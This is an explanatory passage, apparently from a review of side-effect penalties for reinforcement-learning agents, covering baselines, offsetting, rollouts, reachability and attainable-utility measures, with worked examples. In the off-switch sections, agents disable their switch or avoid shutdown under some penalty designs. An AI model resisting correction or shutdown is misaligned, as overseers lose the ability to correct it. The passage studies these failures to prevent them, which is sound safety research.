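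Chance events make it harder to remove the interference incentive. The 2020 paper describes a room in which, 10% of the time, a person walks in and knocks over a vase. The agent should not interfere in those cases, and it should not break the vase itself in the other 90%. Averaging over the possible baselines does not achieve this. If the penalty for a broken vase is 5 points, an agent that stands still while the person knocks it over would lose 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points, because the vase survives in 90% of the baseline runs, so the agent would again have a reason to stop the person. The baseline has to be what would have happened on that particular occasion. A simulator can replay the run with the same random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

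### Offsetting in Vase

The agent in Vase earns 50 for taking the vase off the belt. The episode lasts 20 steps, and moving does not reduce the reward. The designer wants the agent to rescue the vase and then stay put. An agent without a side-effect penalty does this almost every time and scores 0.98.

With the starting-state baseline, every deviation measure did well in Vase. The vase is unbroken in the starting state, and the task is to keep it that way, so the penalty agrees with the task. A combination of baseline and measure that makes the agent take the dish from the diner in Sushi also makes it protect the vase, because the formula doesn't distinguish between preventing an event when that is the task and preventing one when that is a fault.

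With the inaction baseline, many combinations scored 0. The agent took the vase off the belt, collected the 50 points and then put it back on the belt, where it broke. The vase also breaks if the agent does nothing, so a rescued vase is a deviation from the baseline. The agent is penalized for this deviation at every step until the actual state matches the baseline again.

A hypothetical example, not a result from the experiment, shows how strong this incentive is. Suppose the rescue earns a reward of 50, a rescued vase has a deviation of 0.1, β is 10, and there is no discounting. Under the inaction baseline, the agent then loses 1 point for each step the vase is off the belt. If it rescues the vase on step 4 and leaves it off the belt for the remaining 17 steps, including step 4, it gets 50 − 17 = 33. If it puts the vase back after 2 steps, it gets 50 − 2 = 48.

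Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent loses 1 point on the step where it rescues the vase and none afterwards, so its return is 49 if it leaves the vase off the belt. Putting the vase back also differs from doing nothing, so the agent is penalized again. If this second penalty is at least as large as the first, the return is at most 48.

| β | Inaction: leave it off | Inaction: put it back | Stepwise: leave it off | Stepwise: put it back |
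|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.3 | 49.8 | 49.9 | at most 49.8 |
| 10 | 33 | 48 | 49 | at most 48 |
| 100 | −120 | 30 | 40 | at most 30 |

Under the inaction baseline, the agent scores higher by putting the vase back at every positive β, because it has already collected the 50 points and loses no reward by breaking the vase. A larger β increases this advantage, which explains why tuning β did not fix the inaction baseline in the experiment. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that the agent will offset whenever taking the vase off the belt carries any penalty.

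Lindner and colleagues trace the problem to the way designers write task rewards. The agent is rewarded for taking the vase off the belt but not for the consequence, an unbroken vase, even though that consequence is the reason for the task. A designer can hardly assign a reward to every consequence of a task. The penalty does depend on the consequence, so the agent receives points for completing the task and loses points for as long as the vase stays unbroken.

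The stepwise inaction baseline removes this conflict because the agent receives the penalty for each action at the same step as the reward. Once the vase is on the floor, doing nothing leaves it there, so the agent has no remaining penalty to reduce. All the deviation measures performed well with this baseline.

### Measures that escape offsetting

Two measures avoided offsetting even with the inaction baseline: undiscounted unreachability, and undiscounted relative reachability when it counted only losses. Without discounting, a measure depends only on whether the agent can still reach a state, not on how long it takes. An agent that has rescued the vase can still put it back and let it break, so it can reach every state it could have reached without the rescue. The rescue therefore has a deviation of zero, and there is nothing to offset.

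This no longer works when reachability is discounted. With the discount of 0.99 that Krakovna and colleagues used, a baseline state four moves away has a reachability of 0.99⁴, or about 0.96. Its unreachability is then about 0.04, which is small but enough to make the agent put the vase back.

Once the vase has broken in the baseline, an agent that rescued the vase can reach states with a whole vase, which cannot be reached from the baseline. A measure that counts only losses leaves out these extra states, while one that counts any difference penalizes the agent for having kept the vase whole.

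| Environment and deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi: unreachability | leaves dish | leaves dish | leaves dish |
| Sushi: relative reachability, attainable utility | interferes | leaves dish | leaves dish |
| Vase: unreachability, undiscounted | keeps vase | keeps vase | keeps vase |
| Vase: unreachability, discounted | keeps vase | offsets | keeps vase |
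| Vase: relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | keeps vase | keeps vase | keeps vase |
| Vase: relative reachability, all other versions | keeps vase | offsets | keeps vase |
| Vase: attainable utility, losses only | keeps vase | mixed | keeps vase |
| Vase: attainable utility, losses and gains | keeps vase | offsets | keeps vase |

The mixed result is for an agent that avoided offsetting only some of the time. Krakovna and colleagues say this was probably because its training had not converged. They left undiscounted attainable utility out of the experiments for a similar reason.

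Turner and colleagues found the same two failures when they changed the baseline in their own method, so the failures are less likely to be specific to one program. Both groups used tiny environments chosen to expose these incentives, and a designer could have predicted most of the results by hand. As with the box environment, the results show that the problem exists but not how common it would be.

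Undiscounted measures avoid this problem, but they don't penalize reversible changes, so the agent may leave every door open and every chair overturned as long as it could put them right. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend the stepwise inaction baseline for any penalty meant to cover reversible changes too. With that baseline, however, the agent is penalized only on the step when it acts. If it puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole at the end of that step, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. To catch such delayed effects, the program has to simulate what happens if the agent does nothing after the action, and even this gives the agent no reason to repair the damage it has set in motion.

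## Delayed effects, repairs and unsafe default actions

With the stepwise inaction baseline alone, the penalty does not capture delayed harm. If a robot sets a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase falls off the end and breaks two steps later, the baseline by then includes the breakage, so the robot receives no penalty for it.

The deviation measures that Krakovna and colleagues tested make the problem worse, because they depend on what the agent could still do from a state if it acted optimally. A vase on the belt counts as safe because the robot could take it off again, even if it never does.

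### Looking further ahead

The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a simulated continuation in which the agent takes only no-op actions. The program runs one rollout from the actual state and one from the baseline state and compares them. The vase breaks in the first and stays whole in the second, where the robot is still holding it. Krakovna (2020, posting as Vika on the forum LessWrong) notes in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that the rollouts need only a partial model of the environment, one that predicts the result of a no-op action in each state.

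Turner and colleagues' planning agents simulated an action followed by no-ops up to step 9, then compared only the final states of the rollouts. The results did not depend much on rollout length, provided the rollout was long enough for the relevant events to happen. But this comparison misses any damage that occurs after the final step.

To avoid choosing one step, Krakovna and colleagues compare the rollouts at all later times. Let V(s) be some value of a state, such as how easily the agent can reach a state with a whole vase, and let I(s) be the state that follows s after one no-op action. The rollout value of s is a weighted average of V along the rollout:

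```
RV(s) = (1 − γ) · [ V(s) + γ·V(I(s)) + γ²·V(I(I(s))) + … ]
```

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. A full deviation measure calculates RV for many values V and combines the differences between the actual and baseline states.

In the conveyor-belt example, let V be 1 until the vase breaks and 0 afterwards. The baseline state has a rollout value of 1 because the vase never breaks there. The actual state has a rollout value of (1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 1 − γ² because the vase lasts for two terms of the sum. The difference is γ², or 0.81 if γ is 0.9. If the vase breaks after n no-ops, the difference is γⁿ, so later harm counts for less.

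| Vase breaks after | One-step comparison | Comparison after 9 steps | Rollout value, γ = 0.9 | Rollout value, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 no-ops | 0 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 20 no-ops | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.82 |

A program does not have to add up the whole series for every state. The sum implies a recursive formula:

```
RV(s) = (1 − γ) · V(s) + γ · RV(I(s))
```

The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor of 1 − γ on the last term, which does not follow from the sum. If nothing moves unless the agent acts, I(s) equals s, so RV equals V and the rollouts make no difference. The recursion assumes that each no-op has one possible outcome. Krakovna and colleagues had no stepwise results for an off-switch environment because their implementation relied on this assumption, which did not hold there.

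### An off-switch that acts two steps later

Turner and colleagues show how much a one-step comparison can miss with the example of a robot that shuts down after two time steps unless it first disables its off-switch. The penalty depends on how much reward the robot could still collect under an auxiliary reward function, which the designer adds only to measure impact. Here that function gives 1 point for each step the robot is still running.

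A robot that disables the switch immediately can collect 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.996, the value in their experiments, this is 250. Turner and colleagues give the value of waiting for one step as γ/(1 − γ), or 249, because the robot can still disable the switch on the second step. The one-step comparison therefore charges only 1 for disabling the switch, before multiplying by β. (If the robot also earns its point while it waits, as their definition of the reward suggests, the charge is 0.)

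If the robot does nothing at all, it shuts down and collects no more reward. Rollouts can compare this outcome with disabling the off switch. In one rollout, the robot disables the switch and then stands idle but running. In the other, it never touches the switch and shuts down. The attainable reward differs by 250 between the two.

They tested this in a gridworld called Correction, where the robot must disable the switch to reach its goal. The best outcome is to leave the switch alone and the task unfinished. Without rollouts, their agent left the switch alone only when β was above 1, and at those weights it never finished an episode by reaching the goal. With rollouts, it left the switch alone at β = 0.67. Even with rollouts, a version that penalised only losses still disabled the switch, because staying on increases what the robot can collect.

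### Why the agent leaves the door open

With rollouts, the agent receives the penalty for delayed harm when it sets the harm in motion, so it has no reason to prevent the harm afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) show this with an agent that must open the front door of a house to go to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. The agent could save the vase by closing the door behind it.

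When the agent opens the door, the rollout from the actual state contains an open door and, soon afterwards, a broken vase, while the rollout from the baseline state contains a closed door and a whole vase. The agent therefore receives the penalty for the breakage at that step, whatever it does next. Once it is outside, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so leaving the door open matches the baseline and adds no further penalty.

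For illustration, suppose the shop is worth 50 points, each action costs 1, and the penalty for a broken vase is 5. Ignore discounting, and let the deviation reflect only the vase. The agent's returns are then:

| Baseline | Leave the door open | Close the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts, penalising losses only | 43 | 42 |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts, penalising all changes | 43 | 37 |
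| Inaction since the start | 43 | 47 |

With the stepwise baseline, closing the door takes one extra action and removes none of the penalty. If the measure penalises all changes, the agent loses another 5 points for saving a vase that would otherwise have broken. A larger β does not help, because with a penalty of 50 instead of 5, both routes have negative returns and the agent stays at home. With the inaction baseline, the vase stays intact in the comparison state, so the agent avoids the penalty by closing the door.

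Vika gives a more serious example. A car has to accelerate to reach its destination, and once it is moving, its default is to continue at the same speed, run a red light and hit a pedestrian. The agent receives a penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so the agent would probably receive a further penalty for braking.

In a comment on the post, Stuart Armstrong called the stepwise penalty time-inconsistent, meaning that an agent would give up reward now to restrict its own later choices. In the door example, suppose the agent could fit a spring that closes the door automatically while it is still in the house. The vase would then stay intact in the rollout, so the agent would give up almost 5 points for the spring. Yet once outside, it would not give up 1 point to close the door itself.

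*Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* explains why the other two baselines do not have this problem. The starting state and the state after continued inaction do not depend on the agent's actions, so a penalty measured against either works like an ordinary reward function. The stepwise baseline depends on the previous state, which the agent's actions helped to produce.

### Allowing repairs without undoing the task

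Closing the door and putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt are both forms of offsetting, since in each case the agent undoes an effect of its own earlier action. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the effect is part of the task. The agent opens the door only to get to the shop, and that task doesn't involve breaking a vase. The agent at the conveyor belt takes the vase off to keep it from breaking, so putting it back defeats the purpose of the task.

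The stepwise inaction baseline removes the incentive for both kinds of offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues favoured it in an earlier paper, but in 2020 they recommended comparing with inaction since the start of the run, so that the agent has a reason to repair delayed damage. The task reward must then stop the agent from undoing the task. They think it is reasonable to expect the designer to write such a reward, because listing the effects that belong to the task is part of specifying what the agent should do.

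They propose rewarding every state in which the task is complete, instead of the action that completes it. In the earlier conveyor-belt calculation, the agent received 50 points for the rescue and then lost 1 point for every step the vase stayed off the belt. Suppose it instead receives 3 points for each of those steps. If it leaves the vase off the belt for the remaining 17 steps, it gets 17 × (3 − 1) = 34 points. If it puts the vase back after 2 steps, it gets only 4. Putting the vase back now ends the reward as well as the penalty, so the agent no longer gains by undoing the task. The penalty per step must still be below 3 points, or the agent will not rescue the vase.

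Lindner and colleagues make three objections. First, states in which the task is complete can have side effects of their own, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent accept them. For example, the robot might leave the rescued vase where people will trip over it. Second, many tasks have no completion state, because the agent earns reward throughout the run. Third, continuing to reward the agent after it has finished removes its incentive to undo the task, but also gives it a new reason to avoid being switched off.

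For designers who cannot write such a reward, Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent receives a task reward. After the vase rescue, the comparison starts with the vase off the belt, so the agent has nothing to offset. On the way to the shop, the agent receives no reward until the end, so the comparison still starts with a closed door and a whole vase. The program also has to run inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the run. Otherwise the agent could avoid the penalty by reaching the shop before the wind knocks the vase over.

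This method assumes that rewards are rare. If an agent received some reward on every step, its baseline would restart on every step, making it the same as the stepwise inaction baseline. The objection about tasks without a clear end therefore applies here too.

Lindner and colleagues propose identifying a task's consequences with a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each event to the events it directly causes. The task's consequences are the events that the goal state directly causes. A suitable baseline would stop the agent from undoing these events but let it undo anything else. A rescued vase stays whole because the agent took it off the belt, so the agent may not put it back. Arriving at the shop does not cause the vase at home to break, so the agent may close the door. The method needs a causal graph of the environment, which the designer may not have. Lindner and colleagues leave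 open how to extend the method to tasks without a goal state. They suggest causal influence diagrams, which also represent an agent's decisions and rewards, as a possible framework.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

In the examples so far, a no-op action has usually meant standing still in a room, but for an agent driving along a winding road, it means letting the car leave the road. Krakovna and colleagues point out that such an agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would also spill in the crash caused by inaction. If the measure penalises all changes, the agent may even be penalised for staying on the road, because every turn of the wheel prevents a crash that happens in the baseline.

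The inaction baseline can fail in the same way. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent takes over a moving car from a human driver, and doing nothing from then on also leads to a crash.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest a different default, such as following the road, but find it hard to define one that does not depend on the task. Lindner and colleagues consider using a policy that experts know to be safe, though writing one takes time and is not always possible. In the discussion under Krakovna's post, Turner proposes training a simpler policy to represent what would normally happen and using it in place of the no-op action. Much of the difficulty would then be in training a sensible default.

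An unsafe default action is acceptable when the baseline only has to filter out effects the agent did not cause. But if a car is speeding toward a bend, the agent may have accelerated it and so helped cause the crash that would follow from the default action. Lindner and colleagues conclude that researchers must find safe baselines before impact penalties can be used in tasks that need continuous control.

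Inaction also causes problems inside a rollout, because the simulated agent cannot act again after the action being tested. If a robot jumps over a gap, the simulation includes the jump but none of the movements that prepare for landing. The rollout therefore ends in a fall, and the robot receives a penalty for damage it would have avoided.

Lindner and colleagues recommend research on other rollout policies, such as the agent's current policy. A rollout with that policy would include the landing, but it would require a model that predicts the results of all the agent's actions, and the penalty would change whenever learning changed the policy. If the stepwise baseline still assumed inaction, the agent outside the house would also still gain nothing by going back to close the front door.

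### Chaotic environments

In a chaotic environment, a tiny difference between two states grows until the later states have little in common. Weather is the standard example. A robot that crosses a room disturbs the air slightly, and a detailed enough simulation might show different weather weeks later. Almost any action then appears to have an enormous effect when its outcome is compared with a rollout in which the robot stands still.

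Lindner and colleagues argue that no choice of β solves this. A large β makes the agent do nothing, while a β small enough to let it move may no longer deter real harm, because the measure cannot distinguish harm from chaotic change. The problem is worst when ordinary actions such as walking trigger chaotic change. It matters less when only an unusual action, such as firing a weapon, does so, because the agent rarely needs to take it.

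Better prediction can make the problem worse. An agent with a powerful physics simulator foresees the change in the weather and is penalized for it, while an agent with a crude model does not foresee it and avoids the penalty. Limiting the simulator would be a poor remedy, since an agent needs good predictions to avoid causing harm. Armstrong and Levinstein propose describing the world in coarser terms, so that small differences disappear. Lindner and colleagues reply that some chaotic effects, including the weather, remain visible in a coarse description. An advanced agent might also develop a more detailed description of its own.

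The other proposal is to compare probabilities instead of single trajectories. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, partly as a result votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The breakfast changed who won, but they do not count it as high impact, because many trivial events could have swung such a close election.

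When two single trajectories are compared, Alice wins in one and Bob wins in the other, which is the largest possible difference. Suppose, for illustration, that Alice's chance of winning was 50% with biscuits and 50.1% with apricots, a difference of only 0.1 percentage points. An AI that rigged the count for Alice would raise her chance from 50% to nearly 100%, so comparing probabilities distinguishes the effect of rigging from the effect of apricots.

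In the version that Lindner and colleagues describe, the program calculates the probability of each later state twice, once given the agent's actions and once given the baseline's. Both calculations average over all disturbances that the agent did not cause, and the penalty depends on the difference between the two sets of probabilities. Without this averaging, chance events can affect the penalty as if the agent had caused them, a problem noted in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*.

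In the earlier example, a person knocks over a vase 10% of the time. Averaging gave the agent a reason to interfere because the program compared one actual outcome with many possible baselines. If the program instead compares two sets of probabilities, both include a 10% chance of a broken vase when the agent does nothing, so the penalty is zero.

The designer still has to choose a measure of the difference. The usual choice, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, becomes infinite if an outcome has zero probability in one set of probabilities but not in the other. This happens in Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal because the AI is certainly on in one set of worlds and certainly off in the other. They suggest bounded measures but leave open whether these would work. They also warn that an AI might produce probabilities that look similar by the chosen measure while steering the world towards its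 own goal. In their 2021 review, Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact penalty that implemented the comparison of probabilities.

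## How the size of a deviation is measured

Krakovna et al. and Turner et al. measure a deviation by comparing what the agent could still do from the actual state with what it could do from the baseline. A broken vase counts as a deviation because the agent can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole. A measure could instead count the objects that differ between the two states, but the designer would then have to list the objects and judge how much each one matters.

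### Reachability

The reachability of a state y from a state x is

```
R(x; y) = max over policies of E[ γᵣᴺ ]
```

Here N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and γᵣ is a discount factor of at most 1. A state's reachability R is 1 from itself and 0 from any state with no route to it. With γᵣ = 0.99, a state three moves away has a reachability of 0.97. If the route includes a jump that fails half the time and leaves the agent stuck, the reachability drops to 0.49. If γᵣ is 1, R is the probability that the agent ever reaches y when it follows the best policy for getting there.

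Krakovna and colleagues' program learned these numbers as the agent explored. After each move from one state to another, the program updated R(x; y) if the agent could get from x to the start of the move and from the end of the move to y, because it could then also get from x to y. This method assumes that every action has only one possible outcome.

Reachability depends on the number of steps needed to reach a state, but not on the reward lost along the way. A state one step away has a reachability of 0.99 even if that step would bring a large negative reward. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding a term for such losses.

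### One vase or a hundred

The simplest deviation measure is unreachability, which depends only on how easily the agent could get back to the baseline state:

```
d(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)
```

Any irreversible action makes the baseline state unreachable and raises this measure to its maximum of 1. An agent that breaks one vase therefore receives the same penalty as an agent that breaks a hundred. This is especially harmful when the task requires an irreversible action. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a measure based on reversibility does not distinguish between breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire. With the starting state as the baseline, a cook who has broken one egg has already reached the maximum deviation, so burning down the kitchen adds nothing. With the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent receives a new penalty for each irreversible action, but the penalty for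 knocking over a shelf of vases in one action is no larger than the penalty for knocking over one vase.

Relative reachability replaces the single baseline state with an average over all states:

```
d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )
```

The sum runs over every state x, and |S| is the number of states. Each term is the amount by which x is harder to reach than it would be from the baseline. If x is easier to reach, its term is zero.

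Krakovna and colleagues work through a four-state environment with two vases and no way to repair either. The table shows which states the agent can reach, with γᵣ = 1.

| Reachable from | Both whole | Only vase 1 broken | Only vase 2 broken | Both broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both whole | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only vase 1 broken | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only vase 2 broken | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both broken | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

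Suppose the agent has broken vase 1, and both vases are whole in the baseline. The agent has lost two of the four states, so d is 1/2. Now suppose only vase 2 is broken in the baseline. The agent has lost only the state in which vase 2 alone is broken, so d is 1/4. It has also gained the state in which vase 1 alone is broken, but the formula ignores gains.

With discounting, the first deviation becomes (1 + γᵣ)/4, slightly below 1/2. On the board from the earlier examples, the robot that breaks the vase loses 9 of 19 states, so 0.5 was a realistic value for d.

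Breaking both vases loses three of the four states and gives a deviation of 3/4, so the deviation grows with the damage, but each additional vase adds less. If an agent can break each vase in a room independently and nothing else matters, breaking k of them gives a deviation of 1 − 1/2ᵏ, which is 0.5 for one vase and about 0.999 for ten. With the stepwise inaction baseline, breaking the tenth vase adds only about 0.001, so an agent that has already broken nine has almost no reason to avoid breaking it.

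### The box that has to move

Krakovna and colleagues tested the measures in the box environment, where the shorter path leaves the box stuck in a corner and the longer one pushes it to the right. The agent earns 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 per move. A hidden score of 1 means the agent took the longer path, and 0 means it left the box in the corner.

The agent scored 0 without a penalty. It also scored 0 when the penalty used unreachability, with any of the three baselines. With relative reachability or attainable utility, it scored close to 1 with all three baselines.

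Unreachability failed because both pushes, into the corner and to the right, are irreversible. The agent can push the box back from the right, but it then stands on the other side of the box and can't restore the exact starting state. Both pushes therefore have a deviation of 1, and the penalty gives the agent no reason to take the longer path. A larger β doesn't help because it raises the penalty for both pushes equally. Relative reachability gives the push into the corner a larger deviation because it makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, far more states than the push to the right does.

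The forum post *designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* points out that no choice of baseline can correct this failure. Interference and offsetting come from the baseline, but a suitable deviation measure can sometimes hide them, as undiscounted relative reachability did for the rescued vase.

### From states to goals

An agent can lose more than access to states. If a robot damages a machine so that it runs at half speed, the robot may still be able to produce every state that it could before, only more slowly. Attainable utility covers such losses more directly. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which play no part in the task, and the program calculates the most reward the agent could collect under each one:

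```
d(s; s′) = (1/n) · Σ | Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s) |
```

Here n is the number of auxiliary functions and Vᵢ(s) is the attainable utility of state s under function i. Because of the absolute value, losses and gains both count as deviations.

Relative reachability is nearly a special case. If the designer supplies one auxiliary function per state, which pays 1 for reaching that state and nothing otherwise, attainable utility becomes reachability, provided the agent can collect each reward only once. Krakovna and colleagues therefore write both measures in a general value-difference form:

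```
d(s; s′) = Σ wₓ · f( Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s) )
```

| Measure | What x stands for | Vₓ(s) | Weight wₓ | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | a state | how easily the agent can reach x from s | 1 / number of states | counts losses only |
| Attainable utility | an auxiliary reward function | the most reward the agent can collect from s | 1 / number of functions | counts losses and gains |

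A designer can choose f independently of the rest of the measure, for example to count gains in reachability as well as losses, or to count only losses in attainable utility. Unreachability fits the same form if the baseline state is the only x, because R(s′; s′) is 1. Unreachability ignores the amount of damage because it includes only one source of value.

The sources of value also determine how fast the deviation grows. Suppose a room contains 100 vases, all whole in the baseline, and the designer supplies one auxiliary function per vase, which equals 1 if that vase is whole and 0 if broken.

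| Vases broken | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility, one function per vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1 | just under 1 | 1 |

The attainable utility penalty now grows in proportion to the damage, but β has to be 50 times larger than with relative reachability to protect a single vase equally well. The designer also had to know that vases mattered.

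The general form applies f to each source of value before adding the results, so a gain in one place cannot cancel a loss in another. Krakovna and colleagues show why this matters by comparing their measure with empowerment, a single number for an agent's control over its environment. If an agent replaced one object with another, it could lose access to some states and gain access to as many new ones. Its empowerment might then stay the same, and under a penalty on lost empowerment, the agent would not be penalized for destroying the original object.

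### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues built their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), on the Q-function. They compare the agent's action a with the no-op action in the same state:

```
penalty(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op) |
```

The penalty adds up the differences across all the auxiliary reward functions. Suppose there are three, and the robot could collect 2, 7 and 4 under them after moving right, compared with 6, 7 and 3 after standing still. The absolute differences are 4, 0 and 1, so the penalty is 5. If only losses counted, it would be 4. Turner and colleagues also divide the sum by a normalising factor before multiplying it by β.

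The formula amounts to a stepwise inaction baseline, but this version needs no simulator because the agent learns Q for the no-op action by trying it, as it does for any other action. With 30 auxiliary functions, it keeps 31 Q-tables, one for each function and one for the penalised task reward, and updates all of them after every move. Turner and colleagues prove that these estimates converge under the usual conditions for Q-learning.

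Relative reachability requires a number for every pair of states, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of states. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact calculation is not practical beyond gridworlds and suggest using a set of representative states. They also define a version that gives partial credit for reaching a similar state, for use in large environments where an agent may never see exactly the same state twice. AUP, by contrast, requires learning only one Q-function per auxiliary reward.

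The auxiliary functions don't have to describe anything the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues generated them by giving each state a random reward between 0 and 1. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) hopes that an agent which stays able to pursue random goals also stays able to pursue the correct one. This depends on goals having shared requirements. For example, a crate stuck in a corner blocks the agent's way whether the agent's goal is to reach a window or a shelf.

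The small number of functions needed is evidence for this assumption. If the ability to pursue one goal had little to do with the ability to pursue another, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of functions before one resembled "don't have side effects". Turner and colleagues used 30 by default and found that five were enough. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used only one, in much larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life.

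### Five tests and seven agents

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds. In four of them, the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal cell and must avoid a particular side effect:

- Options: pushing a crate into a corner.
- Damage: bumping into a person who paces back and forth.
- Correction: disabling an off-switch that would otherwise end the run.
- Interference: stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

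In Offset, the agent is rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and the side effect is putting the vase back on the belt. Runs last at most 20 steps. A hidden score subtracts 2 from the task reward if the side effect occurs, so an agent that completes the task and causes the side effect scores −1, less than an agent that does nothing.

The model-free agent, which used only learned Q-values, trained for 6,000 episodes. It acted at random for the first 4,000 and 20% of the time after that. When γ was far below the default of 0.996, the auxiliary values depended mainly on the agent's immediate surroundings, so just moving led to a substantial penalty. As γ approached 1, the agent needed more experience to learn the auxiliary values, and its performance in Options fell.

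The other agents with a penalty had perfect models and planned nine steps ahead. Full AUP used the stepwise inaction baseline, inaction rollouts and absolute differences. Turner and colleagues then changed one design choice at a time.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without a model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
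| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Ordinary Q-learning, no penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

A pass means the agent achieves the best available outcome, which in Correction means leaving the switch alone and not reaching the goal. The ordinary Q-learning agent passes Offset and Interference because those tests check for faults that a badly designed penalty introduces. The agent has no penalty to reduce, so it has no reason to put the vase back or stop the pallet.

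The table doesn't show that attainable utility is a better source of value than reachability. The relative-reachability agent used the inaction baseline and counted only losses, and whenever it failed a test, the AUP variant with the corresponding choice failed too. Turner and colleagues expect it to pass all five tests with a stepwise baseline and absolute differences, though they did not run that version. The results favour their choice of baseline and of f, but the tests are so small that one bad choice usually determines the result.

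### Counting losses or all changes

Tong and colleagues count only negative effects in their penalty, because a designer rarely minds if an agent becomes more capable of doing what people want. Turner and colleagues also penalise gains, to discourage the agent from preventing people from switching it off.

If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an agent that stays on by hiding in the factory can collect more reward than it would in the baseline, where it does nothing. A measure that counts only losses leaves out this gain, so the agent can avoid correction without a penalty. A measure that uses absolute differences gives the same gain a large penalty.

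Krakovna and colleagues tested this in their version of the off-switch environment, without the stepwise inaction baseline. Their results agree with those of Turner and colleagues on the choice of f but not on the starting-state baseline.

| Baseline and changes counted | Krakovna and colleagues | Turner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state, all changes | leaves switch | disables switch |
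| Inaction, losses only | disables switch | disables switch |
| Inaction, all changes | leaves switch | leaves switch |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts, losses only | not tested | disables switch |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts, all changes | not tested | leaves switch |

Krakovna and colleagues think the starting-state baseline protected the switch because disabling it is irreversible. Turner and colleagues attribute their agent's failure to the delay before shutdown. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* notes that the two sets of results are similar except for this disagreement.

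The effect of f also depends on what happens in the environment when the agent is switched off. Krakovna and colleagues note that their result does not hold in another gridworld, where the interruption leaves the agent stuck in place while the run continues.

Penalising every change makes the agent less useful. An agent that repairs a jammed door makes the rooms behind it reachable, and absolute differences penalise it for this just as they would for jamming the door. Krakovna and colleagues warn that such a penalty can hinder desirable changes more than a penalty that counts only losses does. The designer therefore has to choose between an agent that may resist being switched off and one that loses points for improvements. Turner and colleagues accept the penalty on improvements because the people in charge must be able to correct the agent if its reward turns out to be wrong.

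### A bonus for keeping later tasks possible

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues start from the reason side effects matter. People may want the agent to do something else in the same environment afterwards, and an agent that has broken the vase cannot later put flowers in it. They therefore add a bonus for the ability to complete possible future tasks:

```
bonus(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)
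```

Task i is to reach a particular goal state. F(i) is the probability that it will be the next task, and Vᵢ(s) is the reachability of its goal state from s. The paper gives every possible goal state the same probability. More complicated tasks matter less than they might seem to, because an agent that preserves each of two vases also preserves the ability to do any task that needs both.

The factor D(s) is 1 in the final state of a run and 1 − γ in every other state. These values come from treating 1 − γ as the chance that the current task ends at each step and a new one begins. The final state then counts as much as staying in that state forever, so the agent cannot avoid the consequences of damage by finishing early.

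On its own, this bonus led the agent to take the dish from the diner in Sushi. To remove the incentive to interfere, Krakovna and colleagues introduce an imaginary reference agent that has followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, since the start of the run. Both agents then set out for the goal of the future task, and the real agent earns the reward for it only once both have arrived. If they need n and n′ steps respectively, and there are no chance events, the value of the task is

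```
Vᵢ(s, s′) = γ^max(n, n′) = min(γⁿ, γⁿ′)
```

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the reference agent is five steps from the goal. The task's value is 0.59 if the real agent is two or five steps away, and 0.43 if it is eight steps away. If the reference agent can never reach the goal, the value is zero whatever the real agent does. For example, the real agent gains nothing by saving the dish, because the diner has eaten it in the reference agent's world.

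This removes interference. The larger of n and n′ is always at least n′, so no behaviour can earn a larger bonus than following the default policy. An agent with no task therefore does best by leaving things as they are.

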